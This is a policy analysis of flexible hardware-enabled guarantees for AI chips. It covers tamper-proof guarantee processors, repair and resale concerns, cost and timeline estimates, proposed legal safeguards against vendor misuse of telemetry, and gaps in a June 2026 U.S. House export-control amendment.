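Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would prevent a chip's owner from lying about its use without necessarily letting the vendor set the rules. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything outside. This processor could check a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and sign the result without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, and the design allows anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to control them.

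In theory, this solves the main problem with the owner override. The operator can't forge a report, and the vendor can't change a rule if the required signatures belong to others. But Petrie and colleagues designed flexHEG mainly for states that don't trust each other, and it does less to limit a vendor's commercial power. The AI chip inside the enclosure would still need the vendor's firmware, so the vendor could lock features or stop supporting used chips.

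Repair could also become harder. If someone opens the enclosure, the system wipes its secret keys, and it may also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. A legitimate repair shop could trigger this as easily as a smuggler. Petrie and Aarne want designs to allow regular maintenance or to keep working after some parts fail, but a strong enclosure would still favour whoever had permission to open it.

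The rule-makers might also abuse their position. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that requiring several major states to agree would reduce the danger. A system that only verifies claims would be safer still, because nobody could use it to switch off a customer's chips.

FlexHEG is not ready for use. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still classes such designs as needing research and lacking working prototypes. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much routing all the chip's traffic through it would reduce performance.

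Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the hardware, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. If serious work began in January 2027, the change would therefore finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. Their rough guess is that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with strong support from their leaders. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million, though the actual cost of the hardware is unknown.

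A faster option is to replace a server's network card with one that does the guarantee processor's job. Petrie and Aarne think companies other than the chip vendor might be able to build this card, which would reduce the vendor's influence. An added card would be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip than a built-in processor, so the operator would also need a secure enclosure or regular inspections.

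### Legal rules to match the designs

Technical measures can't stop a vendor from charging too much or delaying a signature. Five legal rules would address most of the remaining abuses.

**Purpose limits on data.** A vendor that receives data for export compliance should use it only for compliance and for keeping the chips secure and working. It should not use the data, even in aggregate, to set prices, allocate chips, make investment decisions or run its own cloud business. Unlike the EU Data Act's protection for users, this limit shouldn't depend on whether an operator rents its chips to others.

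If a buyer passes the export check, the vendor should have to register the transfer by a deadline and charge no more than its costs. In the earlier case of 800 idle GPUs, a ten-day limit would cut the lost rental income from about $1.7 million to $576,000. Making the vendor pay compensation for delays it causes would be safer than automatically approving every application still pending at the deadline, because smugglers could flood the system with applications.

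After a qualified independent workshop repairs governance hardware, the vendor should re-enrol the hardware by signing firmware and approving new measurements, on the same terms and as quickly as it does for its own workshop.

**Non-discriminatory verification** would add independent testing to Bechtold's rule. The vendor would publish its security requirements, and any product that an approved laboratory found to meet them would pass. Testing would cost money and take time, which could be a serious burden for a small open-source project such as Nouveau.

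**Audit and penalties.** Auditors would need the vendor's records of who viewed customers' telemetry, and its delivery and approval times. The size of the fine should reflect the chance of getting caught. In the earlier renewal example, telemetry let the vendor charge one busy neocloud about $1.75 million more a year. If auditors caught one such case in ten, the fine would have to exceed:

$1.75 million ÷ 0.1 = $17.5 million

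If better records let them catch half of all cases, $3.5 million would be enough.

### What the June text lacks

The amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 contains parts of these rules, mostly written for other purposes.

| Safeguard | Closest provision in the June text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits on data | Public comment on secure sharing; priority for confidentiality in enhanced mechanisms | Any limit on a vendor's commercial use of the data |
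| Transfer as of right | Security requirements for re-exports and transfers within a foreign country; a record of each end-user | A right to transfer, a deadline, a limit on fees and an appeal |
| Re-enrolment after repair | Reasonable time to verify or repair a security mechanism before a report is due | A duty to accept chips from qualified independent workshops |
| Non-discriminatory verification | A choice of several mechanisms | A duty to accept equally secure products, and an independent operator for the "trusted" landmark server |
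| Audit and penalties | On-site audits of customers' chips; export-law penalties | Audits of vendors, and an offence that covers commercial misuse |

The section contains none of the five safeguards in full, so a vendor that used location data to set prices wouldn't break it. The penalties look strong, since any breach of the section would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, but the threat of them might give a cautious vendor a reason to reject rival firmware or independent repairs.

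The text also applies two existing provisions of that Act. One restricts the public release of information the government obtains, but it doesn't limit what a vendor does with its own copy. The other exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the federal law on administrative procedure, including its usual provisions for judicial review. An operator that thought the final rule gave a vendor too much power could therefore struggle to challenge it.

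Commerce could fill some of the gaps itself. It must consult privacy experts, and its regulations could name an independent landmark operator or set a deadline for re-enrolment. Its power to control a vendor's prices or sales practices is much less clear because the text is about detecting diversion, so an explicit clause from Congress would be safer.

The table below matches the main kinds of misuse with the safeguards that fit them best.

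| Misuse | Design safeguard | Legal safeguard | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature charges | Separate governance and product keys | A ban on making permission to run depend on other payments | The vendor can still charge a high price for the feature |
| Exclusion of rivals | Open governance firmware and an independent verifier | Non-discriminatory verification | The vendor can present a commercial reason as a security one, and testing is expensive |
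| Resale limits | An ownership transfer standard, with shared control of lost-key recovery | Transfer as of right to eligible buyers | Software subscriptions may not transfer, and a buyer can pass the check and smuggle later |
| Repair limits | Replaceable parts and a re-enrolment procedure | Equal terms and deadlines for qualified workshops | Strong tamper protection makes repairs inside the enclosure difficult |
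| Data misuse | Yes-or-no answers, with detailed records kept at the operator's site | Purpose limits, audits and fines | Investigators get fewer leads, and auditors may miss informal use of the data |
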